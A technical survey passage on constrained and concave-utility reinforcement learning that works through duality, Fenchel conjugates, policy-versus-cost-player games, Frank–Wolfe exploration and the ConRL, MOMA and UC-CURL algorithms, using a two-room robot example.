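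Neural networks that represent policies usually end in a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities and gives every action a positive one, so they can approach a deterministic policy but never reach it. This limitation does not matter much. Ying and colleagues assume that the reachable occupancy measures and their limit points make up all of K. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) assumes only that the reachable measures and their limit points form a convex set. Wolf and colleagues show that a softmax with a separate score for each state-action pair comes within ε of any stationary policy if the scores can range up to about ln(|A|/ε), where |A| is the number of actions. They prove this for environments in which a run can start in any state.

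A real network may be too small to approximate every policy closely. Suppose it can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, measured by the sum of absolute differences. Paternain and colleagues prove that its occupancy measure can then match the policy's to within ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. For linear constraints, they also prove that the network's dual value falls below the true optimum by at most an amount proportional to ε/(1 − γ) and to the size of the rewards and multipliers. They concede that many policy networks in use can't approximate every policy, because these networks output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

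They tested this in a grid world where the agent has to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When the researchers maximized the Lagrangian exactly at every step, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly. They then made the policy coarser by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share action probabilities, and the gap grew. With the coarsest grouping, the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

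Strong duality can also fail when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) evaluates each policy by its worst case over a range of transition probabilities, and constructs an example with a positive duality gap. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The proof above fails under uncertainty because a policy's occupancy measure depends on the environment. A policy that produces the average of two occupancy measures in one environment generally doesn't do so in another.

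### The multiplier does not identify the policy

One might hope to find the optimal multiplier, turn it into a reward and hand that reward to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The natural reward to use is the gradient of the Lagrangian at the optimum, its *pseudo-reward*. For the robot at x = 0.8, the two rooms have pseudo-rewards of

1 + μ*(−ln 0.8 − 1) ≈ 0.44 for L, and

0 + μ*(−ln 0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.44 for R.

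The bonus for visiting the neglected room exactly cancels the reward for being in L, so every policy is optimal and the algorithm could return the one that never leaves L.

This is an instance of Lemma 1 of Zahavy and colleagues, mentioned earlier, which shows that some convex problems cannot be reduced to maximizing a fixed reward. They conclude that an optimal dual variable is generally not enough to recover the optimal occupancy measure. Their algorithm instead averages a sequence of policies learned under changing rewards.

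Maximizing the robot's Lagrangian with the entropy term included would give the right answer, since its only maximum is at x = 0.8, but this is no longer a standard reinforcement learning problem. With a linear constraint, even maximizing the full Lagrangian would not identify the right policy. If the designer replaced the entropy floor with a cap of 0.8 on the L-share, the optimal multiplier would be 1, and the Lagrangian would be x − (x − 0.8) = 0.8 for every policy.

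### What can fail without slack

Suppose the robot must spend exactly half its time in each room. The designer can write this as (x − 0.5)² ≤ 0 or as |x − 0.5| ≤ 0. Both constraints allow only x = 0.5, so p* = 0.5, and no x satisfies either one with strict inequality.

With the squared form, the Lagrangian is x − μ(x − 0.5)². For μ ≥ 1 it is highest at x = 0.5 + 1/(2μ), which gives

D(μ) = 0.5 + 1/(4μ).

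The bound approaches 0.5 as μ grows but never reaches it, so no finite multiplier is optimal. The robot's L-share is 0.51 at μ = 50 and 0.501 at μ = 500. With the absolute value, the Lagrangian is x − μ|x − 0.5|, and D(μ) is exactly 0.5 for every μ ≥ 1.

The difference comes from the slope of the function P at t = 0. Loosening the limit from 0 to a small t raises the best reward to 0.5 + √t in the squared form and to 0.5 + t in the other. Both functions start at t = 0 because no policy can meet a tighter limit. The square root has infinite slope there, so no line of finite slope touches it from above, whereas the linear function has slope 1.

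Slater's condition is therefore stronger than assuming that a finite optimal multiplier exists. It also ensures that the set of optimal multipliers is bounded. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) uses a version of this property, that the dual function D can stay below a given level only on a bounded set of multipliers. For the absolute-value constraint, the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded because it contains every multiplier from 1 upwards.

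In both forms the lowest bound still equals, or comes arbitrarily close to, p*. K is closed and bounded, so for continuous f and g a general minimax theorem rules out a duality gap even without slack. In unbounded problems, slack doesn't guarantee that a solution exists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the example of minimizing e⁻ˣ subject to x ≥ 0, which has slack and no duality gap, but no x achieves the minimum.

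Some ordinary safety requirements have no slack. For example, a complete ban on a hazardous region requires the share of time spent there to be at most 0, and no policy can go below 0. With an ordinary reward, this problem is a linear program. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) relies on the fact that strong duality holds for any linear program with a feasible solution, so a finite Lagrange multiplier is enough to enforce the ban. A finite multiplier may not be enough if the agent maximizes entropy. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as the agent begins to visit a new room, so in the two-room building no finite multiplier keeps an exploring robot entirely out of R.

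An entropy floor set at the highest value any policy can reach has no multiplier, just like the squared constraint. For the robot, that value is ln 2, about 0.693, while a slightly lower floor of 0.69 has a multiplier of about 6.3. Even when a little slack remains, the size of the multiplier depends on how the constraint is written. If the L-share has to be within 0.01 of one half, the multiplier is 1 for the absolute-value form and 50 for the squared form.

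*Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and colleagues, 2025) treats slack and the existence of a finite multiplier as separate assumptions. To get within ε of the optimum of a smooth problem, one of its methods needs roughly 1/(θε) evaluations of the functions and their gradients if the slack is θ, and roughly 1/ε² if there is none. Another method requires a finite multiplier but no slack, and needs roughly λ/ε evaluations, where λ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier.

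The same distinction appears in penalty methods, which subtract a large multiple of some function of the violation from the objective. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty such as the square usually matches the constrained problem only in the limit as its coefficient goes to infinity, while some non-smooth penalties match it exactly at a finite coefficient. Wolf and colleagues accept this limitation in their penalty method, which uses the square and needs no slack.

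### Fenchel conjugates

When f and g are linear, the Lagrangian is the expected total of the reward r − μc plus a constant, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it. A nonlinear convex constraint has no fixed cost per step, but the Fenchel conjugate lets us write the constraint function as a maximum of affine functions, each of which does.

The conjugate of g is

g*(v) = max over d of [v·d − g(d)],

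where v assigns a number to every state-action pair and v·d is the sum of v(s, a) d(s, a). If g is convex and continuous, applying the same operation to g* gives g back:

g(d) = max over v of [v·d − g*(v)].

For each fixed v, the expression in brackets is a linear function of d that never exceeds g(d), and the conjugate term sets the height of this function so that it just touches g. The maximum is at the v whose linear function touches g at the current d. Where g is differentiable, this v is the gradient of g at d.

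The table gives the conjugates of three constraints from the previous section. In the second row, ‖v‖_* is the dual norm, the largest value of v·e over all vectors e with ‖e‖ = 1.

| Constraint function g(d) | Conjugate g*(v) |
|---|---|
| Cost limit: c·d − b | b if v = c, otherwise infinite |
| Distance limit: ‖d − d₀‖ − ε | v·d₀ + ε if ‖v‖_* ≤ 1, otherwise infinite |
| Entropy floor: h₀ + Σ d ln d | ln Σ exp(v) − h₀ |

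The cost limit is already linear, so only one v is available, namely the cost itself.

For the distance limit, write e = d − d₀. The conjugate is then v·d₀ + ε plus the maximum of v·e − ‖e‖ over all e. If the dual norm of v is at most 1, this maximum is 0, reached at e = 0. If the dual norm is larger, v·e − ‖e‖ is positive for some e, and scaling up that e makes it arbitrarily large, so the conjugate is infinite. Zahavy and colleagues use this conjugate for imitation learning. If the distance is the sum of absolute differences, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry, so every entry of v lies between −1 and 1. The best v is then +1 wherever the agent goes more often than the expert and −1 wherever it goes less often.

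For the entropy floor, d ranges over probability distributions. The maximum of v·d − Σ d ln d is ln Σ exp(v), reached when d is proportional to exp(v). Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, list the closely related result for KL divergence from a distribution p, whose conjugate is ln Σ p exp(v). They also point out that the conjugate depends on which d the maximum allows. If d can be any non-negative vector, the conjugate of Σ d ln d is Σ exp(v − 1) instead.

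The Lagrange multiplier is a Fenchel dual variable. Nachum and Dai express a constraint as a function that is 0 where the constraint holds and infinite where it doesn't. For the constraint t ≤ 0, this function equals the supremum of μt over all multipliers μ ≥ 0. If t is positive, μt grows without bound as μ increases. Otherwise, its largest value is 0, reached at μ = 0.

### Linearizing the objective and the constraint together

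The Lagrangian still contains two curved functions. Replacing g by its maximum over v, and f by the corresponding minimum over a reward vector u, gives

L(d, μ) = min over u and v of [(u − μv)·d + F(u) + μ g*(v)].

Here F(u) is the conjugate of −f evaluated at −u. If f is an ordinary expected reward r·d, then F(u) is finite only at u = r, where it equals 0.

For fixed u, v and μ, the expression in brackets is linear in d. However, it is not convex in u, v and μ together, which is required to exchange the order of the maximum over d and the minimum over the dual variables. The product μv is not convex in its two factors, and neither is −μv. Between (0, 0) and (2, 2), −μv goes from 0 to −4, and its value halfway is −1, which is above the average of −2.

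Zahavy and colleagues remove the product by introducing the variable ζ = μv, and Li and colleagues make the same substitution. The problem becomes

max over d in K, min over u, ζ and μ ≥ 0, of [(u − ζ)·d + F(u) + μ g*(ζ/μ)].

The first term is now linear in the dual variables for each fixed d. The last term is the *perspective* of g*, and it is convex in ζ and μ together. To check this, take two pairs (ζ₁, μ₁) and (ζ₂, μ₂) with positive μ, and average them with weights α and 1 − α to get (ζ, μ). Then

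ζ/μ = (αμ₁/μ)(ζ₁/μ₁) + ((1 − α)μ₂/μ)(ζ₂/μ₂).

The two weights on the right add to 1 and g* is convex, so g*(ζ/μ) is at most the same weighted average of g*(ζ₁/μ₁) and g*(ζ₂/μ₂). Multiplying by μ gives the result. Zahavy et al. and Li et al. minimize a convex f, so all their signs are reversed and their expression is concave in the dual variables.

The distance limit shows how simple the result can be. The condition ‖v‖_* ≤ 1 becomes ‖ζ‖_* ≤ μ, and the last term becomes ζ·d₀ + με. With an ordinary reward r, the whole expression is

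(r − ζ)·d + ζ·d₀ + με.

The price μ now sets how far the designer's reward may be altered, and ζ decides where to alter it. For the robot's entropy floor, the expression is

(r − ζ)·d + μ ln[exp(ζ_L/μ) + exp(ζ_R/μ)] − 0.5μ.

At the optimum, r − ζ can equal the pseudo-reward, which is 0.44 in both rooms. The remaining terms then add up to 0.36, so the total is 0.80, the optimal reward.

Once the expression is linear in d and convex in the dual variables, the minimax theorem allows swapping the maximum and minimum. For fixed dual variables, the agent's problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward u − ζ, so an algorithm can alternate between improving the policy and changing the reward. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) finds the same correspondence for limits on how often an agent visits each state. These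 limits become trainable changes to the agent's reward.

If the current d violates the limit, raising μ lowers the value indefinitely, so Zahavy and colleagues warn against choosing the best dual variables in each round. Li and colleagues avoid this by using the multiplier bound to restrict μ to a finite interval and ζ to vectors of length at most μ. The restriction on ζ also relies on their assumption that g never changes faster than d. Entropy violates this assumption because its slope grows without bound as the share of time in any room approaches zero.

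## Solving the problem as a game between a policy and a changing reward

By Fenchel duality, the objective f(d) is the minimum over reward vectors u of the payoff

G(d, u) = u·d + F(u),

where F(u) is the conjugate term. Maximizing f is therefore a zero-sum game.

One player chooses an occupancy measure d to make the payoff large, and the other chooses a reward u to make it small. Zahavy and colleagues work with costs, which are negative rewards, so they call the two the policy player and the cost player. They turn this game into an algorithm whose only demanding subroutine is a standard reinforcement learning program. They adapted the algorithm from a method for general convex problems that Jacob Abernethy and Jun-Kun Wang published in 2017.

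### The meta-algorithm

In each round k, from 1 to K:

1. The cost player sets a reward uₖ, using the occupancy measures from earlier rounds.
2. The policy player learns against this reward and returns a policy with occupancy measure dₖ.

The algorithm outputs the average occupancy measure d̄ = (d₁ + … + d_K)/K, which is the occupancy measure of the mixture policy that gives every round's policy equal weight. It is a meta-algorithm because it does not specify how each player chooses.

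A simple rule for the cost player is *follow the leader*, which picks the reward u that would have minimized the total payoff over all earlier rounds. That total is (k − 1)(u·d̄ + F(u)), where d̄ is now the average so far, so the minimizing u is the gradient of f at d̄. The cost player therefore plays the pseudo-reward at the running average, without computing a conjugate.

With the multiplier μ fixed at its optimum, about 0.72, the two-room robot maximizes the Lagrangian x − μ(0.5 − h(x)) without a constraint. The pseudo-reward is 1 − μ(ln x + 1) in L and −μ(ln(1 − x) + 1) in R.

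| Round | Running share of L before | Reward in L | Reward in R | Policy | Running share of L after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | arbitrary | arbitrary | Stay in L | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | infinite | Move to R and stay | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.78 | −0.22 | Stay in L | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.07 | Stay in L | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.28 | Stay in L | 0.8 |

At a share of 0.8, both rooms give a reward of 0.44 and the running average is optimal. Later rounds move the average away from 0.8, but each new policy has less weight in it, and it returns to exactly 0.8 after round ten. The policy from round 5 never leaves L and has an entropy of 0, so only the average solves the problem. The corresponding mixture may be unsafe to deploy because no single run spreads its time across both rooms.

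The infinite reward in round 2, which comes from the infinite slope of entropy at zero, is a practical problem. Hazan and colleagues replace the entropy with a smoothed version,

H_σ(d) = −Σ d ln(d + σ),

for a small σ > 0. Its slope at d = 0 is −ln σ, which is finite. With σ = 0.01 the reward in R in round 2 is about 3.3, and the robot makes the same five choices. Smoothed entropy never exceeds true entropy and falls short of it by at most σ times the number of states, here 0.02 nats. A floor on the smoothed version is therefore slightly stricter than the original floor. Shrinking σ reduces the error, but the gradient can then change at a rate of up to 2/σ, which increases the number of rounds the theory requires.

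### Why the average converges

The error of d̄ is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. A player's regret compares its choices with the best single choice in hindsight, so it differs from the regret of the agent as a whole. Let A be the average payoff over the K rounds. The policy player's average regret is

R_π = max over d of (1/K) Σ G(d, uₖ) − A,

and the cost player's is

R_c = A − min over u of (1/K) Σ G(dₖ, u).

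Because G is linear in d, the average of G(dₖ, u) over the rounds equals G(d̄, u). Its minimum over u is f(d̄), so

f(d̄) = A − R_c.

Now take an optimal occupancy measure d*. Since f(d*) is the minimum of G(d*, u) over all u, it is no larger than G(d*, uₖ) in any round. Averaging over the rounds gives

f(d*) ≤ (1/K) Σ G(d*, uₖ) ≤ A + R_π.

Subtracting the equation from the inequality gives f(d*) − f(d̄) ≤ R_π + R_c. Wang, Abernethy and Levy (2021) prove the same bound in *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* for any payoff that is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's.

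We need f to be concave only at the start, to write it as a minimum of linear functions. For a non-concave f, that minimum is the lowest concave function lying above f. The players can still solve the game, as Zahavy and colleagues point out, but its value is only an upper bound on the maximum of f.

### Choosing the players

The most direct policy player is a *best response*, which fully solves the reinforcement learning problem for the current reward. Because it chooses dₖ after uₖ is revealed, it does at least as well in every round as any fixed d, so its regret is never positive. The error is then at most the cost player's regret.

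Follow the leader has an average regret of order (log K)/K if f is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a bounded rate. *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (2018) attributes this regret bound to the conjugate of f, which is strongly convex when f is smooth. A strongly convex function curves upward at some minimum rate everywhere, so the best reward in hindsight moves only a little from one round to the next.

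If f is not smooth, follow the leader can fail to converge to the optimum, however long it runs. Suppose a robot serves two tasks, and f is the smaller of the two tasks' average rewards. Room 1 gives a reward of 1 for the first task and 0 for the second, room 2 does the reverse, and room 3 gives 0.9 for both. Staying in room 3 gives f = 0.9. But follow the leader always uses the reward of the task with the lower average so far, choosing either task if they are tied. The best response to that reward is always room 1 or room 2, never room 3, so the running average approaches an even split between rooms 1 and 2, where f is only 0.5.

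*Mirror descent* avoids this by changing the reward gradually. Each new reward is a compromise between lowering the payoff against the latest occupancy measure and staying close to the previous reward. In the example, it can start with equal weights on the two tasks. The rooms then give rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so the robot goes to room 3 and the weights don't change. Wang and colleagues bound the total regret by the sum of a term proportional to 1/γ and a term proportional to γK, where γ is the step size. Choosing γ proportional to 1/√K balances these terms and gives an average regret of order 1/√K. This rate is slower than (log K)/K but doesn't require f to be smooth. Zahavy and colleagues nevertheless think follow the leader is typically the best cost player in practice.

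Solving a full learning problem in every round is expensive, so they also consider policy players that make a single update per round. Their main example is UCRL2, an algorithm for unknown environments with a fixed reward. It keeps a set of transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, and follows the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable of them. Zahavy and colleagues make two changes: they supply the current reward instead of estimating it, and recompute the policy at every step. They state an average regret of order

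D S √(A log(K/δ) / K),

with probability 1 − δ, for S states and A actions. D is the environment's diameter, the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect.

They state the result for arbitrary reward sequences, but they give only a proof sketch, and it can't be right in that generality. The sketch measures regret by the rewards the agent collects. Suppose that at every step the reward is 1 in the room the robot is not in and 0 in the room it is in. The best policy for each of these rewards earns 1 per step in the long run, yet the robot never collects anything, even if it knows the transition probabilities. For a smooth f, the rewards that follow the leader produces change more and more slowly, which probably rules this case out, but the proof would have to use that fact.

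### Frank–Wolfe and maximum-entropy exploration

Playing follow the leader against a best response is equivalent to a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe proposed in 1956 for maximizing a concave function over a convex set. At the current point, the method replaces the function with its linear approximation, finds a point of the set where that approximation is highest, and moves part of the way there. In the game, follow the leader supplies the linear approximation, the best response finds the point of K, and averaging makes the move. The method never projects a point back onto K, which is useful because K may be known only through the policies that the agent can run.

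The weights in the average affect how fast the method converges. With equal weights, the error bound is of order (log K)/K. Weighting round k in proportion to k removes the logarithm, and in the two-room example it brings the share of L to 0.8 in four rounds. A *fully corrective* variant re-optimizes all the weights in every round. It needs only two rounds in the example, because it finds the 80:20 mixture as soon as its list contains both "stay in L" and "move to R and stay". If the objective is smooth and strongly concave, this variant's error falls by at least a constant factor per round. Zahavy and colleagues note that Abbeel and Ng had already used both variants for apprenticeship learning, under the names "projection" and "max-margin".

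Hazan and colleagues used the Frank–Wolfe method for maximum-entropy exploration. They give the newest policy a fixed weight η and allow for two kinds of error: the estimated visit frequencies may be off by ε₀, and the learned policy may fall short of the best response by ε₁. If β bounds how fast the gradient changes, each round turns the gap to the optimum into at most

(1 − η) × gap + η(2βε₀ + ε₁ + ηβ).

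The first term shrinks geometrically, so the gap settles at or below 2βε₀ + ε₁ + ηβ. Choosing ε₀, ε₁ and η in proportion to the target error ε guarantees an error of about ε after about (β/ε) log(1/ε) rounds, which doesn't depend directly on the number of states.

The bound is worse for entropy because the smoothing has to become finer as ε shrinks. β then grows like S/ε, and the number of rounds like S/ε². For two rooms and ε = 0.1, their formula gives about 340,000 rounds, although the game above found the optimum in five. Worst-case bounds like this one show how the difficulty scales, but they are a poor guide to how long a particular problem will take.

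The experiments covered two small control tasks, a car on a hill and a pendulum, and a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Visit counts used coarse grids, with Ant's 29 state variables first compressed to seven. The objective was KL divergence from a uniform distribution, which penalizes unvisited states more heavily than entropy does. Entropy rose over the rounds in all three tasks. As the mixture gained policies, Ant reached more distinct locations in the same amount of time. The only baseline chose actions at random, so the experiments show that the method works but not how it compares with other exploration methods. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) runs Frank–Wolfe updates on N agents at once and proves a convergence rate that improves by a factor of N.

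### How many samples the game needs

Solving one reinforcement learning problem to accuracy ε in an unknown environment takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. Zahavy and colleagues combine this sample count with the regret theorem. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the environment.

| Cost player's average regret | Policy player | Rounds | Samples in round k | Total samples |
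|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/K | Best response, accurate to 1/k | 1/ε | k² | ε⁻³ |
| 1/√K | Best response, accurate to 1/√k | 1/ε² | k | ε⁻⁴ |
| 1/√K | UCRL2, one step per round | 1/ε² | 1 | ε⁻² |

For ε = 0.01, the totals are 1,000,000, 100,000,000 and 10,000. The ε⁻² bound depends on the regret bound for UCRL2 and is subject to the gap described above.

All three bounds also assume that the cost player knows the true occupancy measure of each policy. In practice, it has to estimate the measure from samples, and Zahavy and colleagues say that estimating it afresh for every policy brings the ε⁻² bound back to ε⁻³. They conjecture that an agent could achieve ε⁻² by pooling the data from all rounds to learn the transition probabilities and then computing the occupancy measures from those. The bounds also grow quickly as the failure probability δ shrinks, because δ enters with the same power as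 ε. Cutting δ from 10% to 1% multiplies the ε⁻² bound by 100 and the ε⁻⁴ bound by 10,000. Zahavy and colleagues expect that a better proof would replace the powers of δ with a logarithm.

Hazan and colleagues do count the episodes needed to estimate visits. Estimating one distribution to within ε₀ takes about 1/ε₀² episodes, and ε₀ has to be about ε/β, so roughly β/ε rounds take about β³/ε³ episodes in total. For a naturally smooth objective, β is a constant and the total is of order ε⁻³. For entropy, β is of order S/ε and the total includes a term S³/ε⁶, so comparing ε⁻² with ε⁻³ understates the difficulty of an entropy objective.

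### Adding the convex constraint

The robot's run used the optimal multiplier, which a designer wouldn't know. With the constraint included, the payoff is

(u − ζ)·d + F(u) + μ g*(ζ/μ),

and the cost player chooses u, ζ and μ, while the policy player receives the reward u − ζ. Since the payoff is convex in the cost player's three variables together, the regret theorem still applies, and Zahavy and colleagues suggest running mirror descent on all three jointly.

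Follow the leader and best responses are harder to apply to the cost player, because the payoff has no minimum over μ while the running average violates the limit. After round 1, for example, the robot has only been in L, and the payoff with the best u and ζ is 1 − 0.5μ, which falls without bound as μ grows. Capping μ at the bound M from Slater's condition makes the minimum finite, but μ then jumps between 0 and M whenever the running average crosses the limit. The players are effectively maximizing f(d) − M max(0, g(d)), which has a kink at the limit, so follow the leader's guarantee for smooth objectives no longer applies.

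Zahavy and colleagues also mention a game with three players, in which one cost player chooses u and ζ and another chooses μ. They say that this would restrict the choice of algorithm for μ, and leave the regret analysis to future work. The restriction matters, because low regret for each player separately is not enough. Take a limit on the distance from a trusted occupancy measure d₀, where the payoff is

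r·d − ζ·(d − d₀) + με, subject to ‖ζ‖_* ≤ μ.

If separate players control ζ and μ, and both variables start at 0, the ζ player can't move because the length of ζ can't exceed μ. The μ player's objective depends only on the term με, so it keeps μ at 0. Neither player has any regret, and the agent can ignore the limit forever. A single cost player controlling both variables would avoid this by raising them together.

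Their experiment with a convex constraint uses Deep Sea, a grid where only one sequence of actions leads to the positive reward. They required the entropy of the visits to be at least half its maximum, and trained Impala, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, against a follow-the-leader cost player. Impala did poorly without the constraint, but with it did about as well as bootstrapped DQN, a method designed for hard exploration. They don't explain how they kept the multiplier finite. They describe their experiments as a proof of concept on simple grids with a basic, untuned agent. The result is better evidence that an entropy floor helps exploration than that the game reliably enforces a safety limit.

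### Steering the average into a target set

If a designer only needs the constraints to hold, the objective can be the distance from d to a convex set C of acceptable occupancy measures. This is an approachability problem, in which a player tries to steer the average of its vector-valued payoffs into a convex set. David Blackwell developed the theory of these problems in the 1950s. Zahavy and colleagues classify the 2019 method of Miryoosefi and colleagues as an example, in which the cost player uses mirror descent and the policy player uses a best response.

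The distance has the form the game needs:

dist(d, C) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ 1 of [v·d − max over c in C of v·c].

For the Euclidean distance, the best v points from the nearest point of C towards d. The policy player receives the reward −v, so it gains by moving d back towards C. Suppose C allows any L-share between 0.2 and 0.8, which is almost the same constraint as the robot's entropy floor. After a round in L, the reward is higher in R. A round in R then brings the running share to 0.5, which is inside C. The distance is now 0, so the method has nothing left to improve, although the robot earns only 0.5 and could earn 0.8.

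To find the best reward, the designer can add to C the condition that the reward be at least t, and search for the highest t that some policy can reach. Halving the range of t ten times narrows it to about a thousandth of its original size, which requires running the game ten times. With mirror descent, the average may also lie outside C by an amount of order 1/√K. Shrinking C by that margin in advance would compensate, but only if some policy reaches the smaller set.

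### The mean-field-game reading

Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, replace the cost player with a very large population of identical agents, each too small to affect the whole. The reward at each state-action pair is the gradient of f at the population's occupancy measure. This is a *mean-field game*, and its Nash equilibria, where no single agent gains by deviating, are exactly the maximizers of f. In the two-room example with μ fixed, if the population splits its time equally, the reward is 0.78 in L and −0.22 in R. The average agent then receives 0.28, while a deviator who stays in L receives 0.78. The difference of 0.5 is the population's *exploitability*, and it falls to 0 when the share of time in L is 0.8, where both rooms give the same reward. Because f is concave, exploitability is never smaller than the gap to the optimum (here 0.16),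 so it can serve as a stopping test when the optimum is unknown. The Frank–Wolfe method becomes *fictitious play*, in which each new policy is a best response to the average of the earlier ones. Geist and colleagues use this link to prove that its exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/√T after T rounds if f is smooth. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe the mean-field and zero-sum formulations as strongly related.

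The link also lets researchers borrow algorithms from the mean-field literature. Geist and colleagues tried a form of mirror descent that adjusts the policy directly. In each round, it evaluates the current policy under the current gradient, adds the resulting action values to a running total, and turns that total into action probabilities. This takes less computation than finding a best response, which requires solving a full learning problem. They compared it with fictitious play on a four-room grid with known transitions, using four objectives and about the same number of policy evaluations for each method. Mirror descent improved the objective faster on all four, although the final values in the entropy task were nearly identical. They imposed the cost limit in one of the tasks with a squared penalty, which generally enforces a limit only approximately. *Efficient Model-Based Concave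 Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent* later used a regularizer that gives each update a closed form and proved that the resulting method converges.

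## Learning an unknown environment with a shrinking safety margin: UC-CURL

In Zahavy and colleagues' game, exploration depends on the policy player's learning algorithm, and their bounds don't limit how far the agent breaks the constraint while it learns. Another approach is to learn the transition probabilities. The agent counts what happens after each action, solves the convex program with the estimated probabilities, follows the resulting policy for a while, then updates the counts. This is practical when the environment is *tabular*, meaning small enough to store a separate entry for every state-action pair.

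A policy planned from estimates may earn less reward than expected or break the constraint. Under *optimism*, the principle behind UCRL2, the agent assumes that uncertain actions are as good as the data allow, so it tries them and learns how good they are. A *safety margin* tightens the constraint during planning, so that estimation errors cause a violation only if they exceed the margin.

### Optimism in episodes: ConRL and MOMA

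*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) introduced ConRL, an optimistic algorithm. The agent learns in episodes of H steps, and the environment resets after each episode. Each step yields a reward and d kinds of cost. (In all the bounds below, d is the number of costs, not the occupancy measure.) The agent maximizes a concave function f of its expected total reward while keeping a convex function g of the d expected total costs at or below zero.

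The error in the estimates for a state-action pair shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that pair. ConRL turns this uncertainty into a bonus. If the constraints are linear, it adds the bonus to the estimated reward and subtracts it from the estimated costs. A rarely tried action then appears to have a higher reward and lower costs than it probably does, so the agent chooses it. Unless the action really is that good, repeated visits shrink the bonus until the agent chooses other actions.

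When g is convex, subtracting the bonus from the estimated costs can make g larger, for example if g measures the distance from a target. ConRL therefore lets the planner choose the policy together with any reward and costs within one bonus of the estimates. The program remains convex if its variables include the products of visit frequencies and costs.

After k episodes, the objective gap is at most of order L H^2.5 S √(A/k), up to logarithmic factors, and the bound on the constraint violation is d times as large. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and L bounds how fast f and g can change. Both bounds apply to the average over all policies so far. ConRL needs no slack, because it neither tightens the constraint nor relies on a bounded multiplier. The conference version of the paper gave a smaller power of H by mistake, which Brantley and colleagues later corrected. Comparison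 tables in later papers still show the old power.

The best results without constraints have a factor of √S instead of S. Their proofs use the fact that an optimal policy is optimal from every state. With constraints, an optimal policy is optimal only from the start, because it may collect little reward in a rarely visited state to save its cost allowance for states where it can collect more.

MOMA, by Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, recovers most of this loss when there are few costs. Like the approachability methods, it steers the vector of d average totals into a convex target set by planning for one weighted cost at a time, but it plans optimistically so that the agent also explores. The distance to the target set is at most of order

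√(min(d, S) · d · H³ S A / k).

MOMA also avoids solving a large convex program in every episode, and it can optimize a convex objective at the same time under a geometric condition. A limit of zero on the distance to the target set leaves no slack, because a distance is never negative. Yu and colleagues instead assume that the boundary of the target set and the boundary of the achievable totals don't touch tangentially. If they nearly do, the agent can improve the objective a lot by violating the constraint slightly. The bound on the objective gap therefore contains a factor 2/sin(θ), where the angle θ measures how far the boundaries are from tangent. When θ is one degree, this factor is about 115.

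Brantley and colleagues tested ConRL on two grid worlds with episodes of 30 steps and a 10% chance of a random action. In one, a rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks, and in the other, an agent had to push a box without getting it stuck in a corner. Over ten runs, ConRL solved both tasks with far fewer episodes and lower total costs than RCPO and the 2019 method of Miryoosefi and colleagues. On the rover task, it also beat TFW-UCRL2, an earlier optimistic method designed for a single long run. The constraints in both grid worlds are linear because Brantley and colleagues knew of no benchmark with convex ones.

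### Tightening a limit to absorb error

The same paper uses a simple safety margin. Suppose the agent must not exceed a fixed budget, such as a tank of fuel, over all its episodes. ConRL plans with a budget smaller by a fraction ε, chosen so that the reserve covers the largest overrun its theory allows. If the budget is 10,000 units and the overrun is at most 1,000, it plans with 9,000. With high probability, the agent then stays within the true budget.

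The overrun grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the budget must grow at least that fast. The agent also needs a "null action" that uses none of the budget, which guarantees that the tightened problem has a solution.

### How UC-CURL works

*Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) combines optimism and a safety margin in a single run that never resets. The agent maximizes a concave function f of its long-run average reward, subject to g ≤ 0, where g is a convex function of d long-run average costs. It knows the reward, the costs and both functions, but not the transition probabilities.

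UC-CURL divides the run into epochs. When an epoch starts at step t, the algorithm does the following:

1. It sets the safety margin to ε = m √(ln t / t), where m is a constant that the designer chooses.
2. It estimates the transition probabilities from its counts. It also forms a confidence set, which contains every alternative whose probabilities for each pair (s, a) differ from the estimates by at most √(14 S ln(2At) / N(s, a)), adding up the absolute differences.
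3. It chooses a policy and a set of transition probabilities from the confidence set that together maximize f, subject to the tightened constraint g ≤ −ε.
4. It follows this policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled since the epoch began, and then starts a new epoch.

With two states and two actions, a state-action pair that the agent has visited 10,000 times in 100,000 steps has a confidence radius of about 0.19, so each of its two transition probabilities can be off by up to 0.095.

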